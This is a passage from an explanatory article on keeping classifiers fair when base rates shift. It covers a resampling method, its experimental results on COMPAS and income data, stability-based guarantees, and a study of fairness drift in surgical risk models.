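Roh and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 people and many randomly generated classifiers. The classifiers with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness under a strong correlation were no longer the best under a weak one. Ordinary fair training optimizes accuracy and fairness on the training data, so if the correlation there is strong, it tends to produce one of the classifiers that are no longer the best when the correlation weakens.

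Their solution is to resample the training data until its base-rate gap matches the one expected in use. The data contain four cells, one for each combination of label y and group a. If w is a cell's current share of the data and w′ its new share, the method solves

minimize Σ (w′ − w)² over the four cells

subject to α ≤ w′₁₁ / (w′₁₁ + w′₀₁) − w′₁₀ / (w′₁₀ + w′₀₀) ≤ β.

The first subscript is the label and the second is the group, so the expression in the middle is the new base-rate gap. The developer chooses α and β so that the expected gap lies between them, or sets them equal if the gap is known. Further constraints keep the group sizes and the overall base rate within a chosen distance (10 points in the experiments) of their old values. The ratios make the problem hard to solve exactly, so Roh and colleagues replace it with a convex approximation that standard software can solve.

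For example, suppose the lender expects its base-rate gap to halve from 20 points to 10 and wants to keep the groups equal in size. The closest new proportions have base rates of 45% and 35%. A sample of 2,000 would then have 450 good and 550 bad Blue borrowers, and 350 good and 650 bad Green ones. The developer draws such a sample and runs any fair training method on it. Earlier resampling methods try to remove the correlation entirely, but this one keeps as much of it as the lender expects in the new population.

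### How well the resampling worked

Roh and colleagues trained logistic regressions with five random seeds and tested them on data whose base-rate gap was half that of the training data. In the COMPAS and Adult income data, the groups were men and women. They combined the resampling with three existing training methods: a covariance penalty, an adversary, and FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears in training. They required both approval rates and error rates to be close across groups. The table gives the larger of the two disparities in percentage points. Each disparity is the greatest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

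| Training method | Synthetic data | COMPAS | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance penalty | 7.5 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| The same, after resampling | 6.0 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Adversary | 6.8 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| The same, after resampling | 5.4 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| FairBatch | 9.1 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| The same, after resampling | 5.8 | 13.0 | 3.7 |

Resampling reduced disparities in eight of the nine comparisons. In the exception, the adversary on COMPAS, the difference was well within the variation between runs. With FairBatch, resampling also raised accuracy slightly on both the synthetic and the COMPAS data. On the synthetic data, the result was as good as training on data with the new correlation, which gave 5.8 points. On COMPAS, such training did better than resampling, at 9.5 points. An older method that tries to remove the correlation entirely did worse than resampling when each was combined with FairBatch,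 at 7.1 points on the synthetic data and 19.7 on COMPAS.

Roh and colleagues created these test sets by resampling people within each cell. This changes base rates but not the distribution of features within each cell, so by Asiaee and Aryan's theorem a fixed model's error rates in each group would have stayed the same. The gains must therefore come from a better compromise between the criteria, not from correcting error rates that had drifted. The larger base-rate gap in the old data forces a model trained on them to have disparities that are avoidable on the new data.

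These tests assumed that the developer knew the new base-rate gap exactly. Another test, on synthetic data, used a true gap that was 60% of the original. FairBatch with resampling was fairer than FairBatch alone as long as the developer's guess was above 30% of the original gap. A poor guess can still help, but a very low one can make the model less fair.

A more realistic test used income data from the 1990s for training and from the 2010s for testing, so the mix of features had changed as well. From 1,000 of the newer records, Roh and colleagues estimated a base-rate gap of 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. With at most 500 people in the smaller group, their theoretical bound on the error is much looser, at least 12 points at 90% confidence. After resampling, FairBatch's disparity in approval rates fell from 12.8 points to 6.8, and its accuracy rose from 64% to 69%. Training on the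 newer data gave a disparity of 4.4 points and an accuracy of 70%. This test did not cover equalized odds.

None of these experiments measured predictive parity, so a developer who needs equal PPVs would have to check them separately.

A direct estimate of the new gap also requires the outcomes of people in the new population. A lender may wait years for these outcomes, and never learns them for applicants it refuses. Asiaee and Aryan's estimate requires only the new applicants' features and groups, so the lender can compute it immediately, but it is wrong if the features of good or bad borrowers have changed.

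### Guarantees and monitoring

Other researchers try to make a model robust to the change in advance, without estimating it. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair model as one whose behavior stays stable when the mix of groups changes. Under equalized odds, the lender approves 45% of Blue applicants and 35% of Green ones, so its overall approval rate rises from 35% to 45% as the share of Blue applicants goes from zero to 100%. This 10-point rise equals the gap between the two groups' approval rates, so limiting one limits the other. Taturyan and colleagues use this relationship to train models with guarantees for a range of group mixes.

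The guarantee for approval rates assumes that each group's base rate and features stay the same, so it covers changes in a group's size but not in its repayment rate. Their guarantee for equal opportunity allows base rates to change, under the same assumption about features that Asiaee and Aryan make.

Predictive values seldom appear in this research. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images for testing fairness and robustness, measures fairness by differences in approval rates and equalized odds. One exception is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), in which Davis, Dorn and colleagues studied 1.74 million operations on American veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

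At the start, the models came closer to predictive parity than to equalized odds. The TPR was lower for women than for men by 14 points for readmission and 18 points for pneumonia, and the FPR was lower by 11 and 9 points. The PPV gaps were only 2.5 and 1.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. However, the overall PPVs were only 18% and 8%, so these small gaps are weaker evidence of predictive parity than they would be if the PPVs were higher.

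The difference in FPR between women and men then widened for all three outcomes, and for pneumonia it also widened between Black and white patients. The pneumonia model's calibration became more similar for women and men, but only because it got worse for men, so an auditor who looked only at calibration gaps would have recorded an improvement.

Davis and colleagues also kept a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its overall calibration worsened. For readmission, recalibration brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. For death after surgery it slowed the widening of the gap, and for pneumonia it did not change the gap. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women, so its calibration gap was larger than that of the version that was never updated. Men had 91% of the operations, so an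 update aimed at average calibration mainly corrected the predictions for men.
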